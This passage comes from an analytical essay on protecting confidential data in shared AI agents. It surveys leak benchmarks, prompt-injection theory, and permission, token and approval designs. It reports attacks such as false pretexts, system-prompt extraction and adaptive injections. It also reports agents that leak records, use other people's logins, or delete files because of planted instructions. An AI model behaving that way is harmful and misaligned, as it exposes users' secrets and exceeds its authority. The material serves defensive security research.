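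The privacy score is an average over users, so it can understate how often an episode includes a leak. By the last response, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 had a privacy score of 77.8, but it had leaked information to at least one unauthorised user in 36.3% of the episodes. The leak rate matters more to a client who would be harmed if even one person learned their secret.

Yang and colleagues describe a failure in which Claude-3.5-Haiku first refused an unauthorised user. After the user gave a false pretext, the model revealed a confidential session ID stored in the vault, while still saying that direct access to the vault was prohibited.

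The results also change when other people are present. Yang and colleagues reran the same episodes on four models, with only one person speaking to each model.

| Model | Privacy, several speakers | Privacy, one speaker | Utility, several speakers | Utility, one speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
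| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

All four models served authorised users better when those users were alone. With only one speaker, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 kept secrets better, but the other three kept them worse. GPT-5.2 changed the most, from leaking to no unauthorised users in a group to leaking to almost a third of them when they were alone with it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that having legitimate users in the conversation helps the model follow the policy. GPT-5.2's figures also fit a simpler explanation. The model may have been reluctant to answer anyone in a group, which protected the secret but frustrated authorised users, and much more willing to answer someone alone, whether or not that person was authorised. If so, the perfect score would be weak evidence of how well the model applied the list of names.

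The broker's agent talks to each client privately as well as in the shared channel, so the broker would have to test both. Moving the buyer into a private chat doesn't remove the seller's limit from the model's context. If the limit is still there, GPT-5.2's results suggest that a private chat could even be riskier than the shared channel.

### Reading a record without repeating it

In Muses-Bench, the secret is in the model's context from the start. A workplace agent often has to look information up, so it can also protect a secret by never reading it. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) measures reading a secret and revealing it separately.

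They wrote 24 group-chat scenarios set in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. In each one, a "victim" agent has a task and can look up a record with five protected fields, such as a patient's name, date of birth and medical record number. Its instructions allow it to discuss the task but forbid it to post any protected field. Everyone else in the chat is an attacker posing as a colleague. Each participant can look up only its own record, so the attackers can get the victim's data only by persuading the victim to post it.

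The language model GLM 5.2 played the attackers, who used seven conversational approaches, such as urgency or a routine handover. Each of five victim models faced a single attacker in 168 runs and a group of four, who could plan in a private channel, in another 168. The single attacker and the group of four each had 200,000 tokens per run, including planning. A run ended at the first leak or when the tokens ran out.

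| Victim model | Runs with a leak, one attacker | Runs with a leak, four attackers | Runs in which the victim read protected data, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 95.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

The choice of victim model mattered far more than the number of attackers. Four attackers did no better overall than one against any of the five models. Several colleagues acting together could still be more dangerous than one, because the four attackers had to share a fixed budget, while real colleagues would each bring their own time. The chat also included no innocent people, who might have made the victim more careful or made a false story easier to believe.

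When the weaker models leaked, they revealed a large share of the protected fields. By the end of a run with one attacker, Nemotron had posted 85.4% of the fields on average, and Qwen3-8B had posted 91.9%. Each run stopped at the first leak, so all the fields leaked in a run came from a single reply.

GLM 5.2, by contrast, read protected data in 64.3% of its runs against one attacker but posted any of it in only one run out of 168 (0.6%), where it revealed a single field. A model can therefore have protected data in its context without posting it in the chat. But the data can still leak in a later reply. In one run, Nemotron looked up the record, withheld the data in two replies, and posted all five fields in the third.

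### One secret and many attempts

Both of these studies limit how long an attacker can keep trying. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) examines whether an attacker can succeed even once. The study, called Nevan, covers 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it to anyone. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, tried to get the code. An attempt succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

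The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models and failed to obtain it from 50. The other 17 were unreachable or otherwise unsuitable for the test. Excluding those 17, the agent's success rate was about 86%. It also obtained the code from four models released after the researchers had fixed their list.

The task is simpler in one respect than keeping users' secrets from each other, because nobody is authorised to hear the code. The model doesn't have to identify anyone, and a refusal is always right. Many models still failed. But an operator can't infer from one successful attempt how often a model would leak. The code is also random, so it has no meaning that might alert the model to the harm of revealing it. A model might guard a patient's record more or less carefully than a random code, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues don't claim either.

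Several models that scored well in the other studies revealed the code, including Claude-Sonnet-5, GLM-5.3, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.2, which has a perfect privacy score in Muses-Bench. GPT-OSS 120B appears in all three studies. It has a privacy score of 92.2 in Muses-Bench, it leaked in 58.9% of its SwarmLeak runs with one attacker, and it revealed its code in Nevan. These figures don't contradict each other, because the studies count different things (users, runs and models). But an operator can't expect a percentage from one test to hold in a different deployment.

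The 50 models that kept the code include the newest text models on the list from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers kept trying models that had not revealed the code, but about 2,700 conversations in the last phase of the study yielded only one more success. The result depends on the techniques that one agent and its human operator tried, and another attacker might know better ones.

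### What the tests can miss

All three studies detect leaks mainly by looking for known values. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues require an exact match. Farajidizaji and colleagues also accept variations in how a model formats a name or date, and Yang and colleagues count statements that grant access as well as the secret itself. An agent that told the buyer that an offer of 95 was comfortably above the seller's minimum would probably pass all three tests. None of the studies tests for noninterference by comparing replies under two different secrets. If hints and inferences count as leaks, the true leak rates could therefore be higher than reported.

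The scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. In Muses-Bench, a model that says it grants access but never reveals the content still loses privacy points, and a useful summary given to an authorised user counts as a failure if it lacks the required wording. Some of GPT-5.6-Sol's low utility score might come from answers that a real user would have accepted.

All of these tests use invented people and records. Yang and colleagues had human raters judge the plausibility of 60 sampled cases from the access-control and meeting tasks, and the average rating was 4.18 out of 5. When they replaced the model that played the users, the privacy scores of the three models they checked changed by no more than about 5 points, which is within the range of chance. These checks make it less likely that the privacy results depend on one badly written simulation, but they can't show how employees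 who know each other would behave over several months.

Farajidizaji and colleagues relied on members of their own team to judge realism. Their simulated attackers couldn't invent an emergency or claim authority that the scenario hadn't given them, so a less scrupulous person might succeed more often. But every simulated participant was trying to obtain protected data. Few conversations in most offices are like that, so the leak rate over all conversations would be lower than the rate under attack.

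The tests also cover different models. SwarmLeak's five victims are all open-weight models, and the 26 models in Muses-Bench include neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra. Nevan includes both, but measures only whether they kept a code from everyone, not whether they would give the right answer to the finance director and withhold it from the clerk.

### Where instructions work well

With a suitable model, a rule in the prompt can keep protected data out of almost every conversation. GLM 5.2 had such a rule, and no software checked its messages before they reached the chat. It read protected data in about 186 of its 336 SwarmLeak runs but posted some of it in only one. These runs included some with one attacker and some with four, and a model of equal ability kept GLM 5.2 under constant pressure.

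Muse Glimmer's result looks even better, with no leaks in 336 runs. Farajidizaji and colleagues calculate that its true leak rate could still be about 1%. Muse Glimmer also read the protected data in only about a tenth of its runs, and SwarmLeak doesn't score how well a victim does its legitimate work. The model may have been sensibly careful or may have avoided parts of the task that needed that data.

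GLM-5.3's scores in Muses-Bench are more informative on that point, because the model had to serve some people and refuse others in the same conversation. It gave the full content to 92.9% of authorised users and withheld it from 98.1% of unauthorised users. An operator could reasonably find that acceptable for a team whose members might occasionally ask about something they shouldn't see, and whose secrets are embarrassing rather than dangerous.

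The broker's decision is harder because GLM 5.2's 0.6% is the rate for a single run. The risk grows if an attacker can start again, and a buyer who stands to gain $14,000 has good reason to.

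## Whether an instruction can be a security boundary

A security boundary has to hold no matter what the people on the other side try. Several researchers argue that an instruction can't be one, however well the operator words it.

### The argument step by step

1. The operator's rule and a user's attempt to defeat it both reach the model as text in one context.
2. Whether the model follows the rule or the attempt depends on behaviour that it learned in training.
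3. A security boundary has to hold for every input an adversary might choose, including inputs that nobody has tested.
4. Nobody can establish that learned behaviour will hold for all those inputs, so an instruction is not a security boundary.

Step 1 describes an old weakness. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it with SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a form. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the visitor's text. They could do so because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from values, whereas ordinary language has no such grammar.

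*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data the same way, with no enforced separation. Part of the proof concerns step 2: a finite set of training examples can't guarantee that a model will treat every rewording of a request alike. The result applies to one kind of architecture, so step 1 could be false for a model designed to keep instructions and data apart.

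Security differs from ordinary reliability at step 3. A rule that fails once in a thousand ordinary requests will rarely cause an accident, but an attacker can search for a request that makes it fail. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. By adapting their attacks to each defence, Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

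Step 4 does not imply that instructions always fail. A model might never break a particular rule, but its operator couldn't know that from testing. Narisetty and colleagues likewise claim only that defences inside the model give no guarantee.

Adding a program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them may not help either. According to *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), such a program can't make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. This result doesn't cover an outright block, such as refusing to open the seller's store, because a block can allow one request and refuse a nearly identical one.

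### Two runs with the same text

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt formalise part of this argument. They distinguish model-level information, which the model represents or produces, from system-level information, such as who wrote a document and what that person may do. They state in Proposition 1 that, under worst-case model behaviour, no deterministic defence can guarantee that it will block every unauthorised action if it uses only model-level information and the user's request.

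The proof compares two runs in which the agent's context contains identical text. In the broker's case, suppose the text includes a document saying that the agent may send the seller's limit to the buyer. The seller wrote the document in one run and the buyer wrote it in the other, but only the seller has the right to release the limit. A deterministic defence that uses only the text must make the same decision in both runs. It will therefore either wrongly send the limit when the buyer wrote the document or wrongly withhold it when the seller did.

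Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong, because a defence that refuses everything never admits an unauthorised action. The proof shows that no defence of the kind the proposition covers can both stop every unauthorised action and allow every authorised one. This holds even if the defence decides at random. If it sends the limit with probability *q* in both runs, it errs with probability *q* in one and 1 − *q* in the other, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

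### Adding true author labels

If trusted software gives each document in the context a label that names its real author and that users can't forge, the two runs no longer contain the same text, so the proof no longer applies. A model that read the labels correctly could send the limit in one run and refuse in the other.

The conclusion still follows, but now only from the assumption of worst-case model behaviour. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt allow the model to be arbitrary and never trust it, and an arbitrary model can ignore a label as easily as a rule.

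That assumption describes GLM 5.2 poorly, since the model almost never posted protected data in SwarmLeak. It makes more sense as a design rule for an operator who can't predict what an attacker will write. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), attackers can trick models into following planted instructions even after developers have trained them to recognise tags that label text as instructions or data. True labels probably help a well-trained model, but nobody has shown that a model will always respect them. If ordinary software reads the label and blocks the message, the operator has external enforcement, which doesn't depend on how the model responds to the label.

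Labels also can't establish whether a claim is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Knowing who sent the email doesn't show whether the department head approved the refund. Similarly, the buyer might write, in a correctly labeled message, that the seller agreed by telephone to share its limit. A software check could verify that claim no better than the model could, unless the seller could record its consent somewhere the buyer can't write to.

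### What permissions cannot decide

Software that knows everyone's permissions still can't run the agent by itself. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's Proposition 2 states that system-level information isn't enough to choose among actions that are all authorised. Their proof again uses two cases, with the same people, the same permissions and the same two permitted actions, but a different action completes the task in each.

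For example, the broker's agent may have permission both to forward the buyer's offer and to ask the seller for an inspection date. Determining which one the buyer wants requires interpreting the buyer's message. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore have software determine which actions are admissible and let the model choose among them.

### Security relative to an agent that ignores injections

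Noninterference is too strict a standard for such a combination, because without exceptions it forbids even intended disclosures, such as the permitted answer about the seller's gearbox. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same software monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

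Let O(*a*, *s*) be what an attacker observes from the real agent when the attacker supplies input *a* and the secret is *s*, and let R(*a*, *s*) be the same for the reference. In simplified form, the real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*,

O(*a*, *s*) ≠ O(*a*, *s′*) for some *a* implies R(*b*, *s*) ≠ R(*b*, *s′*) for some *b*

An assistant passes this test if an injection never lets an attacker tell apart two secrets that the task itself would not have let them tell apart. Dongol's example is an assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The assistant still passes if an injection obtains the calendar, because a genuine request would have obtained it too, but it fails if an injection obtains a password reset code.

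Suppose the broker's agent reads the seller's limit and then summarises a document from the buyer for the seller only. The reference agent sends the buyer nothing. If text in the document can make the real model send the limit to the buyer, the agent isn't relatively secure. Adding a secrecy rule to the prompt doesn't change this, because Dongol lets the attacker choose which text the model follows and when.

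A monitor can use a "fence", which withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that a fence makes any plan relatively secure under stated conditions. These include that each injected instruction triggers at most one tool call, and that the attacker may see the content and order of messages but not their timing. Once the tools are withdrawn, the agent can't send the buyer anything, even if the task requires it. A monitor that blocks every call also meets the definition of relative security.

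Plain relative security has a weakness that would matter to the broker. Dongol illustrates it with an agent that tells an attacker whether a guess is correct. Suppose the broker's agent tells the buyer whether an offer meets the seller's minimum. For any two possible minimums, the agent's answer to some offer would distinguish them, so plain relative security would accept an injection that reveals the exact minimum at once. Dongol's stricter, "uniform" version fixes the input to the reference agent before anyone knows the secrets and rejects that injection.

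Relative security also requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. An agent whose model chooses each tool call as it goes has no such plan to compare its actions with. *AgentSecBench* (2026) takes a statistical approach instead. It gives an agent either harmless or adversarial input and counts how often a defined violation occurs, such as a reply containing a random marker requested only in the planted text. This gives a failure rate for the tested inputs but no guarantee for others.

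### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

GLM 5.2 leaked in 0.6% of its SwarmLeak runs with one attacker. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attacks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.006, this comes to about 45% after 100 attacks and 95% after 500. Farajidizaji and colleagues point out that even one leaked field can identify a patient or reveal a home address.

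The rate is uncertain because it comes from one leak in 168 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.02% to 3.3%, so the chance of at least one leak in 100 attacks could be from under 2% to about 96%.

A system that never leaked in testing may still leak in use. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) put software checks around four models and measured no leaks in 216 access-control episodes per model. For any one model, the leak rate *p* could still be as high as about 1.4% at 95% confidence, found by solving (1 − *p*)²¹⁶ = 0.05. At that rate, 100 independent attacks would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one leak.

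In this case, however, the operator can check the code as well as the count. Harness-MU's final check blocks any reply to an unauthorised user that contains a protected string, and the privacy score counts a leak only when such a string appears, so the perfect score is almost guaranteed. The score doesn't measure leaks through hints or paraphrases. But anyone can confirm that the code blocks the exact strings by reading it, whereas nobody can confirm an instruction's effect that way.

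Attacks may also not be independent. Suppose one deployment in ten leaks in 6% of attacks and the other nine never leak. The average rate is still 0.6%, but after 100 attacks on each, only about 10% of the deployments will have leaked, not 45%. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test with a similar pattern, in which attackers tried injections against coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. They succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independence would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, so some targets evidently resisted much better than others.

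However, an attack success rate measured with fixed attacks may be far too low for a buyer who learns from failed attempts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of a fixed set of attacks. An automated attacker that revised its approach after each attempt succeeded 96.7% of the time.

Yang and colleagues observed both effects in one model. Claude-3.5-Haiku's privacy score fell from 97% after the first round of conversation to 82% by the fifth, then stayed there. If each later round had carried the same independent risk as the first, the score would have been about 86% after five rounds and 74% after ten.

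### Objections and replies

Models improve, so a rate measured today may soon be out of date and is worth measuring again. But a lower rate mainly means that the attacker needs more attempts. At 0.6% per independent attack, it takes about 115 attacks to reach an even chance of a leak. At a tenth of that rate it takes about 1,155, which a program can still attempt if the operator doesn't limit it. Training against one attack can also make another kind of mistake more common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained to resist injections. Both models received emails that asked for a reply, although the user had authorised only reading. When the emails claimed no special authority, the original model wrongly replied to 49.8% of them and the trained version to 85.1%. Both models are old by now, but the operator of a newer one would have to check for the same effect.

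Human professionals also keep secrets by following rules, and clients accept that a broker may know both limits. But a broker can lose a licence, a client or a lawsuit for revealing one, and will probably remember that the same buyer has already asked nine times. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, and in a fresh session it may not remember the earlier attempts. Firms also don't have to rely on such rules alone, because they can enforce a Chinese wall like Brewer and Nash's.

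A stronger objection is that external checks also depend on assumptions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's guarantee requires an accurate record of everyone who influenced an action. They describe a gateway that forwards one person's genuine message while suppressing another's. The record lists the message's author but not whoever controls the gateway, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Dongol assumes, among other things, that outsiders can't write to trusted sources, which would be false for a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations.

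There is little evidence about how well these checks work against attackers who study them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, software that compares each tool call with a set of privilege rules, on a small model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically against it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tried only one hand-written attack design and describe the result as a single small data point.

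External enforcement can fail, sometimes completely, but engineers can list the paths to the seller's store, test whether software guards each one, and fix any they missed. If the buyer's session has no route to the store, a more persuasive message won't create one. With an instruction, the operator can only try more wordings and count the failures.

### When an instruction is enough

The last objection, that some data is worth little, is correct. The broker can estimate the expected loss by multiplying the chance of a leak by its cost. If each attack has a 0.6% chance of succeeding, 100 independent attacks on a limit worth $14,000 to the other side give an expected loss of about $6,300. Almost any software check would cost more than a leak of the restaurant chosen for a colleague's surprise lunch.

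A prompt-based guardrail is enough when the operator could tolerate an occasional leak, users have little reason to keep trying, and tests of the actual model show that it follows the rule while still serving authorised users. Limiting the number of attempts makes the estimated risk of a leak more reliable. A rule about which internal gossip an assistant should leave out of a team summary could meet these conditions. A prompt-based guardrail is not enough for medical records, the negotiating limits of two opposing parties, or anything that a stranger can attack with automated attempts.

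An instruction should never be the only protection for passwords and access keys, because one leak gives away whatever they open. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that over 80% of the applications it tested on each platform revealed their system prompts. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included instructions against it. We can't tell how much the instructions helped without the same figure for applications that didn't leak. One popular travel-planning application had the key to a mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the key. The developer could have kept the key out of the model's context, as Claude Tag's proxy does with its credentials.

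Instructions are still useful when the operator enforces a boundary in software. The operator can instruct the model to use the director's private chat, or to decline without revealing that a report exists. Instructions can also reduce leaks that a software check would miss. In Fan and colleagues' access-control tests, DeepSeek's replies leaked information in 6.8% of cases before the final check, compared with 0.2% for Qwen's. The check caught every leak because each contained a string on its list. It would have missed a paraphrase, so the only protection would have been the model's compliance with its instructions.

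## Whose permissions a tool call should carry

Software that blocks forbidden tool calls must check each call against someone's permissions. When the broker's agent opens a file in the seller's session, the software could use the broker's permissions, the seller's, or a narrower set created for that task. This choice determines what the seller can obtain through the agent when the model makes a call it shouldn't, whether by mistake or under pressure.

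### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when the seller logs in. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. For example, the drive's records allow the seller to read the seller's store. Delegation lets one party act with some of another's authority, as when the seller lets the agent open the machine's service record on the seller's behalf.

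A program that works for several people can use the wrong person's authority. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in a 1988 article about a compiler (a program that translates other programs). The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

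The operating system applied its permissions correctly, and the compiler did what the user asked. But the compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using to open a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names a resource and grants access to it. If the compiler had required a capability along with the file name, users could only have named files they were already allowed to change.

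An agent with its own login can make the same mistake on a much larger scale, because it accepts requests in ordinary language from anyone who can reach it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted access to their own computers. Each had an owner, but they carried out most requests from other people that didn't look harmful. One agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated ones.

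Another agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number from an email. When the non-owner asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the Social Security number and a bank account number. The model had reacted to how sensitive the request sounded. A permission check would have blocked both requests, because the non-owner had no right to read the owner's mail. Shapira and colleagues report single incidents from agents that had no restrictions on their tools, so we can't infer from their study how often such disclosures happen elsewhere.

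### The same request under three credentials

Suppose the seller asks the broker's agent for the buyer's board minutes, which record that the board approved a price of up to $120,000. The model should decline, but it writes a tool call to read the file. Whether the call succeeds depends on the credential that the surrounding software attaches to it.

If the tool call uses the broker's service account, the drive treats the request as coming from the broker, who has full access to both stores, and returns the minutes. The minutes enter the context of the seller's session, and only the model's behaviour can then keep them from the seller. The agent is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's problem.

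If the agent uses a credential delegated by the seller, the drive applies the seller's permissions and refuses the request, which protects the buyer. However, the credential carries all the seller's rights, including some that the task doesn't need. If the agent reads a document in which the buyer has planted instructions, it might open the file that states the seller's limit of 90 or delete the service record.

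The broker could instead issue a credential for one file and one action. If the seller wants help with a maintenance question, the agent receives permission to read the service record and nothing else.

| Tool call in the seller's session | Broker's service account | Seller's delegated credential | Credential to read the service record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the buyer's board minutes | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
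| Read the seller's price limit | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete the service record | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the service record | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The narrowest credential is difficult to set up because someone has to decide in advance what the task needs. If the model chooses the file after reading the buyer's document, planted text can influence the choice. The seller could pick the file, or the broker's software could fix the list before the agent reads anything from the buyer. Either way, the agent becomes less flexible, because it has to stop and request another credential if, for example, the service record refers to an invoice.

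### Taking identity from the platform

Both narrower credentials depend on identifying the session's user. The chat service or login page identifies the account that sent a message and can pass that identity to the permission check in a field that neither the users nor the model can write to. The purchasing clerk then can't gain permissions by claiming in a message to be the finance director, even if the model treats the claim as true.

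The credential itself also has to stay out of the text the model receives. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that find users' logins in a shared memory. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and filled the memory with 763 past logins. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the five notes retrieved from memory included someone else's login.

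The agents seldom used these logins. DeepSeek Flash used them in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented them as facts about the current user. In a riskier test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's working login and presented it as part of the user's records. Although nobody was attacking the agents, seven models used that login in 80% to 94% of their runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%.

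An agent can use the wrong person's account and still pass a test that checks only whether it finished the task. This happened in 29 runs that passed AppWorld's official check. In one of them, the agent bought the right earbuds with another person's saved card, although a label in its memory named the account's real owner.

So and colleagues compared two versions of a note about an earlier session that differed only in whether each line named the account's owner. Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one. Adding a rule to the agent's instructions was much less effective. When the login appeared as an unlabelled record, a rule to use only the requester's own credentials reduced misuse by Claude Sonnet 5 from 31 of 35 runs to 25.

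Naming the owner helps only if the name is correct. When every line wrongly gave the requester as the owner, DeepSeek Flash used the other person's login in 32 of 35 runs with one wording and in 13 with another. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from an authenticated session, and they treat the label as an addition to access control. An operator can also avoid having the model choose the login. If a proxy holds the logins, as in Claude Tag, ordinary software can select one based on the identity that the platform supplies.

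### Hiding tools that a user may not use

Once the software has identified the user, it can select which tools to offer the model. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to list and call the tools a service provides. An operator could show the model every tool and tell it which ones to avoid, or leave the forbidden tools off the list.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared these approaches using 507 tools for payments, messaging, user accounts and similar work. Each of 200 tasks tempted an agent with one role, such as analytics, to use a tool from another, such as payments. In the first condition, the model saw both roles' tools and received no guidance. In the second, its system prompt listed every permitted tool and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list.

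| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | Forbidden tool chosen, list in the prompt | Forbidden tool chosen, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The 0% follows from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case the model produces the name of a tool that wasn't listed. In a test on a single machine, the proxy took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to prepare a filtered list.

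The percentages for the prompt are harder to apply to current products. Two of the models are small, all three are old, and the test forced them to call a tool every time. In a separate test, Uppala allowed the models to make no call and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the list in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call 99% of the time. The 11.5% from the first test may greatly overstate how often it would misuse a tool when free to decline.

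Hiding tools doesn't ensure that the model uses the remaining ones sensibly. Even behind the proxy, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool for 71% of the requests it couldn't satisfy. On ordinary permitted tasks, Llama succeeded 82.1% of the time with the proxy and 77.9% with the list in the prompt. Qwen succeeded 48.6% of the time with the proxy and 60.7% with the list. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call, so Qwen's lower score came from how it behaved when it saw fewer tools.

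Uppala's proxy also wouldn't solve the broker's problem on its own, because it sorts tools by category. The buyer and the seller both need a tool that reads files, and whether a request is proper depends on which file the tool would read.

### Checking the arguments of a call

The arguments of a tool call are the details that the model fills in, such as a file name, a recipient or an amount. OpenAI's rule that an email action may send only to addresses at one domain checks one such argument, the recipient. Such checks are easy to get wrong, because the software has to work out what the call would do.

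*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports 14,294 trials with 29 models in which stored instructions to delete files conflicted with instructions to keep them. The apparent rate of forbidden deletions depended on what counted as one. It averaged 1.21% if a call had to name the protected folder in its argument, 12.9% if deleting a larger folder that contained the protected one also counted, and 20.2% if any deletion counted. Leong chose the definition that gives 12.9% after seeing the data, and warns readers not to cite the headline results of the paper's first version, which gave only the lowest figure.

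The 12.9% definition is more relevant to an operator, since deleting a folder also deletes everything inside it. A check that only searched a call for the protected folder's name would let many of these calls through.

Leong then built an external check and tested it in 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software accepts a stored record only if it carries a valid signature, is less than five minutes old and hasn't appeared before. It rejected all 750 records that broke one of these rules before any model received them. For deletions, the software issues a token that covers one folder and that the model never sees. It compares the path in the model's call with the token's folder, then carries out or refuses the deletion on real files.

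The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder that their token covered, and the software blocked every attempt. In 34 of these attempts, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led outside it through a link (a kind of shortcut). The software's check followed the link to find out where it led before allowing or blocking the deletion. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34.

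These trials test whether the code works as intended, and they don't measure how well it would resist a determined attacker. They also reveal a limit that better code wouldn't remove. In 42 of them, a correctly signed record contained a request to delete files inside the permitted folder, although no user had asked for this. The agent deleted files in 31 of those. A signature authenticates whoever passed on the record, but it doesn't show that the record's contents carry any authority to order a deletion.

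Some of the agents' restraint was accidental, because Claude Sonnet 5 often reached the length limit on its reply before it could finish a call. With a higher limit, successful deletions rose from 120 to 144 out of 150 when the owner had approved them, and from 31 to 36 out of 42 when they were unwanted.

### Short-lived tokens

A token that lasts for months gives anyone who obtains it months of access. A token for a single task can expire in minutes. OAuth, a widely used family of standards for granting one program access to another, includes a method called token exchange, which dates from 2020. In the broker's case, it could work as follows:

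1. The seller logs in, and the broker's software receives a token that identifies the seller.
2. When the agent needs a file, the software sends this token to an authorisation server and asks for a narrower one.
3. The new token names the seller as the person represented and the agent as the party acting. It works only with the drive, allows only reading, and expires after, say, five minutes.
4. The drive checks the token and applies the seller's permissions. Its log can record that the agent read the file for the seller.

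Because the token names both parties, the drive can let the agent read a file only if the seller has access to it and the broker has approved that kind of access for the agent. Many services offer permissions only for broad kinds of action, such as reading files. To restrict a token to the service record, the broker would need a drive that supports permissions for single files, or a proxy that checks the file name in each call.

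A token should also work with only one service. Under the June 2025 version of MCP's authorisation rules, a server must reject tokens issued for a different service and must not pass the tokens it receives on to another one. Without these rules, a scheduling tool that received the seller's token could present it to the drive and read the seller's files, even though the seller never meant to give it that access.

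Expiry limits the damage from a stolen token, but it can't prevent misuse while the token is valid. The unwanted deletions in Leong's trials all happened under valid tokens for the right folder.

### Approval by the party whose data or money is affected

The remaining way to catch an unwanted call that the rules allow is to ask the person it would harm for approval. If the seller wants the buyer's board minutes, the request should go to the buyer, since the seller would always say yes. By that standard, Copilot shows its private preview in a Teams chat to the wrong person, the one who asked.

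The approval has to cover the exact action. Suppose the buyer approves an offer of $95,000 and the agent then submits one for $115,000. Software can prevent this by storing the approved action with its arguments and refusing anything that differs. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's design, each approved action receives a certificate that records the action, the people who influenced it and the current version of the permissions. The software checks the certificate again just before the action runs, and refuses if anything has changed. Consent also can't create a permission. If the seller isn't authorised to transfer money from the broker's account, the agent can't make the transfer even if the seller agrees to it.

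People who receive dozens of approval requests a day will probably stop reading them. So the broker could ask for approval of offers, payments, deletions and any release of one side's documents to the other, and let the agent read a party's own service record without asking.

### Requiring everyone's permission

These checks all treat one person as the source of a request. But the seller may ask for something after the agent has read text from the buyer, and the resulting tool call may depend more on the buyer's text than on the seller's request. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's Conflux instead checks the permissions of everyone whose information influenced the action.

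Let *X* be the set of people who wrote anything that the agent has read in the current run, together with anyone who supplied the action's important arguments. The permitted actions are

Allowed(*X*) = the actions that every person in *X* has permission to perform

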